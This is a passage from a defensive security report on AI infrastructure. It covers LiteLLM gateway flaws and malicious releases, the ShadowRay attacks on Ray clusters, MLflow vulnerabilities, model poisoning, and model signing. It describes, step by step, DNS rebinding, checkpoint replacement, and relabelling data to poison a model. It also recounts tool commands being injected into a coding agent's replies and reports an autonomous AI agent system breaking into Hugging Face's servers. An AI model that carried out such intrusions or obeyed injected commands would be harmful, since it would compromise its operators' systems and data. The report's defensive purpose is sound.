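The fix in version 1.83.7 restricts the test to administrators and updates Starlette. Administrators can still make the gateway start any tool server they choose, which The Hacker News (2026) calls a design trade-off. It concludes that anyone who gains administrator access can in effect run code. Shriki found another such route through custom guardrails, whose code could run with full control of the host (CVE-2026-59821). This makes the boundary between ordinary users and administrators important, and LiteLLM did not always enforce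 it.

### A missing role check and a redirected request

On October 13, 2026, the security company Check Point published two more flaws that anyone with an ordinary account could exploit. The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing role check on the endpoint that changes the gateway's configuration, so even a read-only account could use that endpoint. At Marrowby, such an account might belong to an accountant who looks up each team's spending on models.

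According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), such a user could change settings, make the gateway load Python code from elsewhere, read files on the server, and overwrite an administrator's login. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* explains the file-reading step. One setting holds the location of the dashboard's logo file, so an attacker could enter the location of a secret file instead. The gateway would then serve that file as its logo without requiring a login.

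The second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, was a form of server-side request forgery. According to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, a user could make LiteLLM send its API requests to a server they chose. Those requests carry the provider's key, so an attacker could simply read it from them. The attack on LMDeploy offered no similarly easy way to extract credentials.

The redirected request scored 5.3, lower than the missing role check's 8.7, even though it exposed the keys that the gateway is meant to protect. As with Triton, the scores were a poor guide to what to patch first.

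Check Point advised everyone to install version 1.83.9 or newer, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But OSV lists the role check as already fixed in 1.83.0, which LiteLLM had released by March 30. If OSV is right, operators could have installed that fix more than six months before Check Point's report.

LiteLLM also lets operators set up routes that forward requests to any address, and it does not check whether the address is internal. Shriki showed that someone with sufficient access can use such a route to obtain the cloud account's credentials. The project's maintainers do not regard this as a vulnerability, so the issue has no CVE number and no fix.

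An attacker who controls the gateway can also change the answers that pass through it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three further flaws (CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217) that together let a default low-privilege user become an administrator and then execute code. The researchers used the compromised gateway to insert tool commands into the answers sent to Claude Code, a coding agent. In their demonstration, a developer typed "hello" and the attacker gained control of the developer's machine.

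### Malicious releases

In March 2026 attackers reached LiteLLM's users without attacking their gateways directly. They first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran on LiteLLM's code. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build system automatically downloaded the newest Trivy release, which copied credentials from that system. The stolen credentials let the attackers publish on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

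On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and environment variables, then sent them to a domain with a name similar to the project's. The attackers needed no prior access to victims' systems because the victims installed the malware themselves.

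PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. A mistake by the attackers helped expose the malware, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. In version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started and then launched another Python process, so copies multiplied until one user's machine ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings.

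Even so, many organisations had installed them, often through automated builds that fetch the latest version. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines. Neither figure measures how many of these organisations the attackers later broke into. Operators who used LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its build fixed the exact version of each package.

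The official image offered no such protection on October 21, when LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as a container image. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace this to a mistake in May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

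On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter that system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account. The attacker used this token to collect tokens from two engineers, switch off the protections on the release system and point that system at a malicious copy of the code. The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a device in the company's office, but the team had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to publish updates faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

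The attacker wanted access to models and, inside LiteLLM's systems, searched mainly for model providers' keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malware also tried to read credentials stored in victims' gateway databases. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to.

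### One place to protect the keys, and one place to lose them

Someone who breaks into a single application behind a gateway should find only that application's key, with its own budget and permissions. If a provider's key leaks, an administrator can replace it once, at the gateway. Without a gateway, Marrowby would have to find every copy in its applications, notebooks and scripts, and would probably miss some. A gateway makes revocation easier, but someone still has to revoke the key, even when staff know exactly which one leaked, as LiteLLM's did in May.

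One successful attack on a gateway can expose every provider key, along with users' prompts and access to the connected tools. Ordinary mistakes can have equally wide effects. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes a LiteLLM update that stopped the company from billing its customers for six and a half days. The company had alerts for runaway spending, but none for spending that dropped to zero. In July another LiteLLM update broke the reuse of cached prompts for some customers, whose daily costs doubled or tripled while the answers remained correct.

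For an organisation with more than a few applications, a gateway is probably still safer than scattered keys. Most of LiteLLM's flaws in 2026 were in tool connections, configuration pages and custom code, which run in the process that holds the keys, and not in prompt forwarding, which every customer needs. Marrowby could block outside access to those other functions and keep most of the gateway's benefits.

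Wiz goes further and recommends that companies protect gateways like their most critical systems, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Wiz sells cloud security, but the year's attacks support its advice. On November 23 LiteLLM announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped harden the software and that more fixes were coming.

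## Training clusters and job schedulers

Many of the attacks on inference servers and gateways exploited a flaw to run unauthorized programs. A job scheduler runs programs by design, so an attacker who can submit a job needs no flaw. For most of its history, Ray has by default accepted jobs from anyone who can reach it. Its developers and outside researchers have disputed since 2023 whether this default is a vulnerability, and attackers have used it in at least two campaigns.

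### How a training job runs

When Marrowby's data scientist retrains the fraud model, she sends the scheduler a description of the job. It contains the command that starts her program, the packages it needs, settings such as the location of the training data, and the resources she wants, for example 16 GPUs. In Ray, the description goes to the Jobs API, which runs alongside the dashboard, a web page that shows the cluster's machines, jobs and logs.

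The scheduler tracks the free processors, GPUs and memory on each machine. It picks two machines with eight free GPUs each and starts 16 processes, one per GPU. Each process works through its share of the past claims and exchanges results with the others over channels that have their own weaknesses.

The program also needs permission to read the claims and write the checkpoints. Operators may put passwords in environment variables or configuration files, or connect a shared folder to every machine. On a rented cluster, they often attach a cloud role to each machine, which gives the programs on it temporary credentials. These methods must work with nobody present, because a run can last for days. They usually also work for any other program the scheduler starts in the same place.

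A scheduler can't easily detect a hostile program by its behaviour, because ordinary training behaves in similar ways. Training keeps the GPUs busy for days, as does cryptocurrency mining. It also reads the whole dataset and writes very large files to storage, much as a program stealing data would. The main difference is who sent the job, which the scheduler can establish only by verifying the sender's identity.

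### The missing login

Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered in August 2023 that Ray's Jobs API did not require a login. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, anyone who could reach the API could submit jobs and delete other people's, and the flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. SC Media's *New critical Ray AI framework vulnerability emerges* reported that Bishop Fox also criticized Ray for not letting administrators give users different permissions, such as read-only access to the dashboard.

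Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, responded on November 30, 2023. It had fixed four of the five reported flaws but did not consider the missing login a vulnerability or a bug. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run code for its users, so anyone with access to the dashboard already has the right to run code there and gains nothing by skipping a login. On this view, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and operators have to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster.

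The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) marks the Ray flaw CVE-2023-48022 as disputed. Its entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), gives the vendor's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

The dispute left administrators without a fixed version of Ray to install. Many administrators manage vulnerabilities by comparing the versions they run with the versions that contain a fix, but the newest version of Ray behaved the same way as the old one. Some scanners do list this flaw, although VentureBeat reported that disputed flaws don't appear in scans at all. Even then, the scan results can't identify an update that will remove it.

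### The first ShadowRay campaign

Oligo, an application security company, disclosed in March 2024 that attackers were using the open Jobs API, and named the campaign ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. Security researchers called the campaign the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through a flaw in AI infrastructure.

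The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and stole credentials. They had controlled some machines for at least seven months, according to Oligo Security, and many machines contained a history of the commands staff had typed. An intruder can use such a history to learn what a machine is for and sometimes to find passwords.

VentureBeat wrote that attackers could exploit the workloads of thousands of companies, while Oligo wrote that hundreds of companies had been exposed. Oligo's figure is safer to use because Oligo did the research, but it counts companies that were open to attack, whether or not attackers broke in.

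Anyscale responded with a tool that lets operators test whether outsiders can reach their cluster. The company described the affected clusters as misconfigured and did not add a login at that point.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Oligo found a second campaign against the same interface. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes it to a different group, which used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

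The attackers first sent a small test job to addresses across the internet. The job contacted an outside service that the attackers were monitoring, so they knew that any server that ran it was open. They then submitted jobs that counted the processors and GPUs and searched for cloud credentials. If one of these jobs failed, they could read the error message in Ray's logs, correct the program and resubmit it.

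The attackers used Ray itself to spread through each cluster. A Ray program can list the machines in its cluster and run a task on a particular one, so the attackers' job sent every working machine a task that installed the malware. They did not need to steal a password or exploit a second flaw to reach the other machines, and a tool that looks for unusual connections between machines would have had little to detect. Infected clusters also searched the internet for more open Ray servers, which made the campaign behave like a worm.

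The attackers' main aim was again to mine cryptocurrency. The malware used about 60% of a cluster's processors so that the owner's jobs could continue, named its processes after ordinary system services, and shut down rival groups' miners. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied, so an administrator relying on the dashboard would have thought the GPUs were idle.

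Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a GitLab repository. GitLab removed the repository on November 5, after Oligo reported it, and the attackers opened one on GitHub five days later. GitHub blocked the attackers' account on November 17, and they had another within two hours. Taking down the repositories delayed the campaign by days at most, because the Ray servers remained open.

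Lumelsky and Elbaz also believe that a language model wrote parts of the malware, based on stylistic features such as long explanatory comments and messages with no purpose. This evidence is suggestive, but the attack did not depend on a language model, since submitting a job to an open scheduler takes little skill.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Some victims had much more to lose than computing time. Credentials that the attackers stole from a job's environment variables and configuration files gave them full control of a live application's MySQL database. On another server, a shared folder held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

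It is less clear whether anyone took the models. Wiz lists models and datasets among what the attackers stole, but Lumelsky and Elbaz, who did the research, write only that attackers could have stolen them.

### An attack through the browser

The attackers in both campaigns needed a direct route to the cluster, so operators who followed Anyscale's network advice were safe from them. CVE-2025-62593, a flaw disclosed in November 2025, gave attackers a way into Ray servers on private networks and on developers' laptops.

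The attack uses DNS rebinding. DNS is the system that translates a site's name into the numerical address of a machine. Browsers have a rule, the same-origin policy, that limits what a script on one site can do with another. The browser decides whether two addresses belong to the same site by comparing the protocol, name and port, and it does not compare the numerical addresses behind the name. An attacker who owns a domain can exploit this as follows:

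1. A developer opens the attacker's page, or opens an ordinary page with an advertisement that loads it.
2. The browser looks up the name of the attacker's site. The attacker runs the DNS server for that name, which returns the address of the attacker's web server, and the page loads with a script in it.
3. The script sends another request to the same name. The browser looks the name up again, and this time the attacker's DNS server returns the address of the developer's own machine.
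4. The browser sends the request to the Ray dashboard on that machine. The name has not changed, so the browser treats the dashboard as part of the attacker's site and allows the request.

To block job submissions from web pages, Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent header, in which a program identifies itself, began the way browsers' headers do. Ray's developers had assumed that a script on a web page could not change this header. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written on Anyscale's behalf, explains that the web standard for such requests allows the change and that Firefox and Safari follow the standard. Chrome departs from the standard on this point, which happened to protect its users.

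A successful attack lets the website's owner run programs on the developer's machine without any further click. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), attackers can also direct the browser to Ray servers elsewhere on a private network. At Marrowby, a claims handler using Firefox on an office computer with a route to the training cluster could have submitted an attacker's job just by reading a web page.

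Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, replaced the header check with proper controls on where browser requests come from. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

There is little public evidence about the attacks behind that listing, and The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that CISA did not publish details. The operators of RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), had tried the flaw on decoy servers as early as November 24, 2025, two days before its CVE record came out. But Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* found that their requests identified themselves as coming from a browser, and Ray's old check rejected such requests. The operators also sent them directly rather than through a victim's browser. The attempts show how closely criminals follow new research, but they aren't evidence that anyone has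 used DNS rebinding against a real developer.

### Tokens, first optional and then by default

Version 2.52.0 also introduced a login, two years after Anyscale promised one. The operator generates a long secret token, which every machine in the cluster and every program that submits jobs must present. This would stop the browser attack even if the other controls failed, because the attacker's script cannot read or guess the token.

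Ray's login was off by default before version 2.59.0, released on October 2, 2026, which turns it on for clusters that a Python script starts on the developer's own machine. If an administrator starts a cluster's main machine by hand without having created a token, that version prints a warning and continues without a login. According to Ray's documentation, from version 2.61 the main machine refuses to start without a token unless the administrator has explicitly disabled the login.

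These defaults will take time to reach most users. Versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up a little over half of Ray downloads in the quarter to October 2026, according to pepy.tech's *ray* page. All of those versions fix the browser flaw, but their login is optional. Automated builds account for many of the downloads, so the figures are only a rough guide to what organisations run.

Ray's token is also a fairly weak form of login. Everyone who uses a cluster shares the same token, so it shows that a sender is allowed in but doesn't identify them. It does not expire, Ray stores it as plain text, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator sets up encryption. If a Marrowby contractor left with a copy, the company would have to restart the cluster with a new token and give it to everyone else.

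### Who should secure a scheduler

Ray's maintainers justify leaving security to the operator partly by Ray's purpose and partly by who controls the network. Ray's documentation makes "platform providers", the teams or companies that supply the machines, responsible for the network. These providers know which computers should be able to reach the cluster, and Ray's developers do not.

Anyscale gave a further reason in 2023. It feared that a built-in login would be a "facade of security" and that operators who turned it on would stop isolating their clusters. This worry was reasonable because a login does not separate jobs running on the same cluster. If an operator relied on it alone, one team's compromised program could read another team's data.

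Critics reply that the software should be judged by how people actually run it, and that most people keep the defaults. Lumelsky and Elbaz found more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet in 2025, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, although some were decoys and such counts are uncertain. Anyscale's warnings did not prevent a second campaign through the same opening 20 months after Oligo exposed the first. Oligo sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in the argument, but its evidence of compromised clusters does not depend on its view of who is to blame.

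When Ray's login shipped switched off by default, the security company VulnCheck published a new CVE that treated the default itself as a vulnerability. It credited the finding to Jonathan Leitschuh, the researcher who developed the browser attack. Six days later VulnCheck withdrew the CVE at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* gives two reasons: the report did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model, and it overlapped with the disputed CVE from 2023. Under the first reason, a vendor can avoid a CVE for an unsafe default by documenting the default as intended.

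The browser flaw is the strongest evidence against the maintainers' original position, because it could be exploited on networks that followed their advice. A developer could run Ray on a laptop that accepted only local connections, behind a firewall that blocked everything from outside, and still be open to attack, because the hostile request came from the developer's own browser. Saglam writes that every machine and service inside the boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. That includes browsers, which routinely run scripts from untrusted websites.

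The check was there because Ray's maintainers already knew that web pages could reach a local dashboard, so the network boundary had never been enough by itself. This is true even if, as the maintainers could argue, the flaw was an ordinary bug in one check and they fixed it. Keeping browsers away from Ray is not practical, since developers use a browser to view its dashboard.

Anyscale has since accepted most of its critics' position. Saglam recommends tokens on laptops as well as in production, and describes isolation and authentication as complementary. The critics have the stronger argument about defaults. Requiring a login by default would probably have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns on most clusters, since the attackers looked for servers that accepted jobs from anyone. It would not have stopped every attack, because some operators disable logins for convenience. The maintainers are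 still right that a login cannot replace isolation.

Platform providers can also set safer defaults for their customers. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a platform for running AI workloads, applies network isolation, authentication and access rules to Ray clusters by default.

### How Slurm and Kubernetes decide whom to trust

Slurm, the usual scheduler on university and research clusters, was designed for many people sharing one large machine. It identifies the person who submits a job, usually through a service called MUNGE, which authenticates users with a secret key shared by all machines in the cluster. The job then runs under that person's operating-system account. If Marrowby used Slurm, ordinary file permissions could stop an intern's job from reading the fraud model's checkpoints. However, an intruder with administrator rights on any one machine can read the shared key and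 pose as any user.

Kubernetes starts containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Its central API server identifies each caller and checks whether the caller's role permits the requested action in the relevant namespace, a named section of the cluster. These rules can be very precise, but anyone allowed to start a container in a namespace can generally start one that reads the passwords and keys stored there.

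Organisations often run Ray inside Kubernetes, but Kubernetes' access controls do not automatically protect Ray. Kubernetes checks who may create a Ray cluster. Once the cluster is running, any container in the same Kubernetes cluster can connect to its dashboard by default. An intruder in an unrelated web application could therefore submit jobs to a Ray cluster that has no login, without making any request that Kubernetes would refuse. Operators can prevent this with network rules. Newer versions of Ray can also use Kubernetes to check whether a caller has permission to use a particular Ray cluster, which gives each user a separate identity in place of the shared token.

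### What a hostile job can do to a training run

If an attacker submits a job to Marrowby's training cluster while the fraud model is training, that job can use much the same files and credentials as the data scientist's, unless Marrowby has added its own barriers between jobs.

The program's simplest attack is to copy data. It can read the past claims the same way the training processes do, and it can also copy the latest checkpoint. A checkpoint from late in training is often nearly as good as the final model, so the thief doesn't have to wait for the run to finish. Blocking the cluster's outgoing connections to unknown addresses would make both thefts harder, and it would also have cut off ShadowRay 2.0's miners from their instructions.

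An attacker who can write to the shared storage can also poison the fraud model. The model is trained on past claims that investigators have labelled honest or fraudulent, so if the attacker relabelled one repair shop's fraudulent claims as honest, the next version would tend to classify that shop's claims as honest. Its overall accuracy would hardly change, because the altered claims are a tiny part of the total.

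Changing the training program has wider effects. The attacker could make it skip certain records or send a copy of each new checkpoint elsewhere. If the program is in a shared folder, every later run uses the altered version under the data scientist's name, even after Marrowby has deleted the original hostile job.

Attackers can also target checkpoints. Long runs often stop because of hardware faults and resume from the last checkpoint, so an attacker can replace that file and either wait for a restart or cause one by stopping the job. The run then continues from the attacker's weights. If the checkpoint is in pickle format, loading it can also run the attacker's code, as Hawkins demonstrated with a model file.

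Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report any altered training run, and most of the ShadowRay attackers wanted to make money by mining cryptocurrency. But miners are much easier to find than altered data, because they use a lot of power and connect to known addresses for weeks. A job that changes a few hundred labels can finish in seconds. To detect such a change, Marrowby would need an earlier record of the data and checkpoints, stored where cluster jobs cannot write.

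## Notebooks, experiment trackers and model registries

A hostile job can spoil Marrowby's fraud model during training. An attacker can also interfere earlier, in the notebook where the data scientist writes her program, or later, in the registry that supplies finished models to production. IBM's security testers interfered at both points using valid logins. In 2026, several flaws in MLflow, a popular tool for tracking experiments and storing models, let attackers in without a login.

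### From notebook to registry

A notebook runs code by design, so anyone who can open the data scientist's notebook can run programs on its server with her permissions. The notebook page also displays the code's results, which in Jupyter, a very common notebook program, can contain a script for the browser. According to JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), such a script can add new code to the notebook and run it on the server. A flaw that lets an outsider insert a script into a page therefore allows remote code execution in Jupyter, while on most websites its effects are limited. JFrog found such a flaw in MLflow's own library, triggered by running an untrusted "recipe", a settings file that should be harmless.

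MLflow combines an experiment tracker with a model registry. It also runs jobs and stores traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI application did. To do this, it holds credentials for object storage, a database and often the training machines, according to CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026).

A pipeline automatically repeats the data scientist's work. It detects changes in the training data, trains and tests a new version of the model, and puts that version into production if it passes. If Marrowby retrained its fraud model every night on newly settled claims, someone who could edit those claims could influence the model without access to any machine-learning tool.

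A model registry lists each version of a model with a label, such as "production", and the location of its files. The files are often in object storage, which has its own permissions.

### What a stolen login gives access to

IBM's X-Force Red team studied these tools twice, each time assuming that the attacker already had valid credentials. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson attacked the commercial platforms Microsoft Azure ML, Google Vertex AI and BigML. Hawkins later extended the work to MLflow and Amazon SageMaker, and showed how to replace models as well as steal them.

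| Platform | Access the attacker started with | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Azure ML | A data scientist's access token, obtained by phishing | Models, and the power to replace them |
| BigML | A key found in a public code repository | Private training data |
| Vertex AI | An access token from an engineer's computer | Models |
| MLflow | A password found in a notebook | Models |
| SageMaker | Cloud keys with read-only rights | Models |
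| SageMaker | Cloud keys that could also write to storage | The power to replace a model |
| SageMaker | Cloud keys with full SageMaker rights | Full control of a notebook's machine |

The attacker took over the notebook's machine by stopping the notebook, attaching a startup script and restarting the notebook. The script ran with the highest privileges.

To replace a SageMaker model, the attacker needed write access to the storage that held the model's files, but only read access to SageMaker itself. Even if a company strictly limits who may approve a model in the registry, anyone with write access to the storage could replace the approved file.

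Attackers may have little difficulty getting valid credentials. In *AI Infrastructure as a Strategic Target in Modern Cyber Conflict* (2026), the security company CloudSEK reports finding more than 100 exposed credentials for machine-learning platforms in three days of searching public code repositories. Some may have expired or belonged to test systems.

Thefts that use a valid login are hard to tell from normal work. Hawkins suggests searching the logs for an account that lists the models, downloads one and uploads a replacement, all within 24 hours. A data scientist who updates her own model may do the same, so someone still has to check each alert.

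### Faults of design and faults of programming

JFrog examined six open-source platforms for its 2024 survey, and its research led to more than 20 CVEs. It divided the faults into inherent faults and implementation faults. Inherent faults come from a format or process itself, such as a model format that runs code when someone loads the file. They have no patch, so users have to know about them. Implementation faults are mistakes that the developers can fix.

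JFrog put missing logins in the second group. By default, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone with network access to them run code through a pipeline. Ray's developers would have called this a design decision, and JFrog acknowledges that most missing logins never receive a CVE, so the two groups are a better guide to who should act than to who will.

The survey also compared what happens after a server loads a malicious model. KServe ran each model in a separate, well-isolated container, so the attacker needed another flaw to escape it. Seldon Core ran all its models in one container, where a malicious model could copy or change the others.

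JFrog expected many more flaws, because the platforms were young and AI experts are rarely security experts. MLflow already had 38 flaws rated high or critical in two years. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* counts 15 critical ones, against two for Jenkins, an older program that automates software releases. The comparison is a little unfair to MLflow, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how many people look for them, and the bug bounty platform huntr specialises in AI software.

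JFrog had pointed out that a popular library from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models and datasets, by default ran scripts supplied with a dataset. Hugging Face changed the default in 2024. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to break into the company's own servers. The disclosure reports no evidence of changes to public models.

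The other warning was about the number of flaws still to come in MLflow. Attackers have also exploited a flaw in an older and more general store, JFrog's own Artifactory, which companies use to store software packages and models. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on September 2, 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

### MLflow's flaws in 2025 and 2026

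Some of MLflow's flaws arose because the server did not properly check file locations. *MLflow Tracking Server* lists one from October 2025 (CVE-2025-11201) that let attackers use the location given for a model's files to run code without a login. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the handling of stored files.

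Turning on MLflow's login did not always protect a server, because the configuration file came with a preset administrator password (CVE-2026-2635). Anyone who used that password could run code as the administrator. Sources disagree on which version fixed this. Tenable's *MLflow < 3.8.0 Authentication Bypass (ZDI-26-111)* gives 3.8.0, but Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), updated in October, gives 3.16.1. Tenable's scanner checks only the version number, so it could wrongly report a server running version 3.10 as safe. Operators should change the password whichever version they run.

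CVE-2026-2652 affected MLflow servers whose operators had set up a login. MLflow combines two web frameworks, and for the newer one it checked logins on only one group of endpoints. For that framework's other endpoints, the function that selects a permission check found none, so MLflow let the request through. LiteLLM's empty identity record was much the same mistake. Outsiders could submit jobs, read the results and cancel other people's jobs without logging in, even though the administrator saw a login page.

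Outsiders could also add false traces, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-2652*. Teams use traces to judge whether an AI application behaves correctly, so an attacker could use false ones to make a faulty application look sound.

MLflow released the fix on February 20, 2026, but the CVE did not appear until May 15. CrowdSec recorded the first attack on July 20 and then counted 129 attacking addresses in 17 days. It inferred that 79% of the attempts aimed to take over infrastructure and only 5% to steal data. This fits the ShadowRay campaigns, in which most attackers wanted computing power.

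Another flaw, CVE-2026-64849, offered a more direct way to steal credentials. MLflow can notify a web address when something changes, and it has an endpoint for testing that address. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), MLflow checked the original address but then followed redirects and looked up the site's name again without checking the result. An attacker without a login could therefore direct the request to an internal service or the cloud metadata service. MLflow also returned the text of the response, so the attacker would not face the difficulty with LMDeploy's image links. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on August 19, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026). Version 3.15.0 fixes it.

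New MLflow features introduced more flaws. Version 3.9.0 added an AI assistant that accepted commands only from the user's own machine, but a malicious web page could send them through the user's browser, much as in the attack on Ray. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2611* (2026), the page could then run any command on that machine through a coding agent. A deserialization flaw in the tools that grade a model's answers followed in October 2026, and *MLflow < 3.17.0* lists it as CVE-2026-116692.

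MLflow 3.18.0, released on November 4, 2026, lets operators refuse all code that comes with a model, but this setting is off by default. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026) lists dozens of permission fixes in the same release. One corrects a fault in which MLflow checked a user's permission for one training run but could then write the uploaded file to another. So many fixes in one release suggest that more such faults remain.

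### How a changed file reaches production

According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-2651*, MLflow did not check permissions on the endpoints that receive large files in parts. Attackers could therefore overwrite other users' files and replace a model without any access to the underlying storage.

Suppose Marrowby's registry lists version 12 of the fraud model as the production version, and an attacker uses this flaw to overwrite its file. The registry entry still has the same version number, label and approval. The inference server does not use the attacker's file until it next loads version 12, perhaps after a restart or when heavy demand requires a second copy.

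Any code in the new file runs on the inference server and can reach whatever the server can, including other models and users' requests. If the file contains only altered weights, the server keeps running normally, but the model approves claims from the attacker's repair shop. An administrator who becomes suspicious could go back to version 11, unless the attacker has changed that file too.

JFrog describes how such an attack could spread. A data scientist downloads a malicious model from a public site, and its code uses her saved credentials to infect every model in the company's registry. Any user's machine or server that loads one of those models is then infected too. JFrog does not report a case in which this happened.

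### Why some model files can run code

A trained model is mostly numbers, but Python programs often save it as a complete object, with its settings and structure. A pickle file stores such an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call a function chosen by whoever made the file, and that function runs while the file loads, before anyone has used the model. Some programs also exchange pickled data over a network, which carries the same risk.

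Like pickle, Keras's H5 format can carry code that runs when a model loads. JFrog demonstrated this with an H5 model that opened the computer's calculator. Hawkins and Thompson mention an attack that used the same technique, in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face contained code that gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded them.

A safetensors file contains only tensor values and a header that lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and position. The loading program copies the values into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to execute. The code that does the model's calculations comes from the inference server's software.

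Safetensors removes this danger, but an unusual model may still need its own Python code, which its makers supply in a separate file next to the weights. The loading program can also have bugs, such as one in Ollama that made it read beyond the end of its data when loading certain GGUF files.

JFrog recommends using only formats that cannot run code and scanning any other files for dangerous instructions. Neither measure would detect altered weights. An attacker could retrain the fraud model on false claims and save it as a valid safetensors file with the expected number and shapes of tensors.

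### What a signature proves

Hawkins advises operators to verify that nobody has tampered with a model. The simplest way is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. Marrowby could record the hash of version 12 at approval and compare it with the file's current hash before each load. But if Marrowby stores the hash next to the file, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace both.

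A digital signature solves this problem. The signer computes the hashes of all the model's files, including settings and any code, and signs the list with a private key. The inference server has the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. Before loading the model, the server checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. An attacker who overwrites version 12 cannot sign the new file without the private key, so the server rejects it.

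A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe or that the signer knew what was in it. If an attacker had relabelled claims before training, Marrowby's data scientist would sign the poisoned model in good faith. Someone who controls the signing system can get a valid signature for anything, as happened in October when LiteLLM's release system signed a malicious version. Marrowby should therefore keep the key where jobs on the training cluster cannot use it.

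Old signatures remain valid, so an attacker could replace version 12 with version 7, which fraudsters had learned to get past, and the signature would still be correct. To prevent this, the signed list has to include the version number, and the server has to check that it matches the version it requested.

A provenance record adds the model's history. The training system records hashes of the training data, the program, any starting weights and the finished files, then signs the record. Marrowby could then require that every production model came from approved code and a known copy of the claims data, which would exclude a model trained in a private notebook. The record would not show whether the data's labels were correct, and an attacker who controlled the training system could falsify it. But if Marrowby later found that someone had altered claims in March, accurate records would show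 which model versions were trained on them.

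## Message queues and the channels between worker processes

Several inference servers use pickle, the format that can hide code in a model file, to pass messages between their processes. Some of these processes unpickle any message they receive without checking who sent it. In November 2025 Oligo, which had exposed the ShadowRay campaigns, reported this mistake in six projects, some of which had copied the faulty code from another.

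### Why one model needs many processes

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from the organisation behind SGLang, describes a model with about a trillion parameters whose weights took up 120 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. With one worker process per GPU, no worker can produce an answer alone.

Developers divide a model's work among processes in several ways, each of which adds a channel on which some process listens for messages. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the workers have to combine partial results many times for every token. Pipeline parallelism gives each worker different layers. Some models contain "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few are active for any one token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. llm-d (2026), an open-source project for running vLLM and SGLang across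 a cluster, combines expert parallelism with separate workers for reading prompts and for writing answers.

### Sockets, brokers and collective communication

A socket is one end of a connection between two programs. vLLM's processes communicate through ZeroMQ, which also handles queueing and reconnecting. The developer can make a socket listen only on its own machine, on one network address, or on every network interface the machine has. ZeroMQ verifies keys and encrypts messages only if the developer turns this on.

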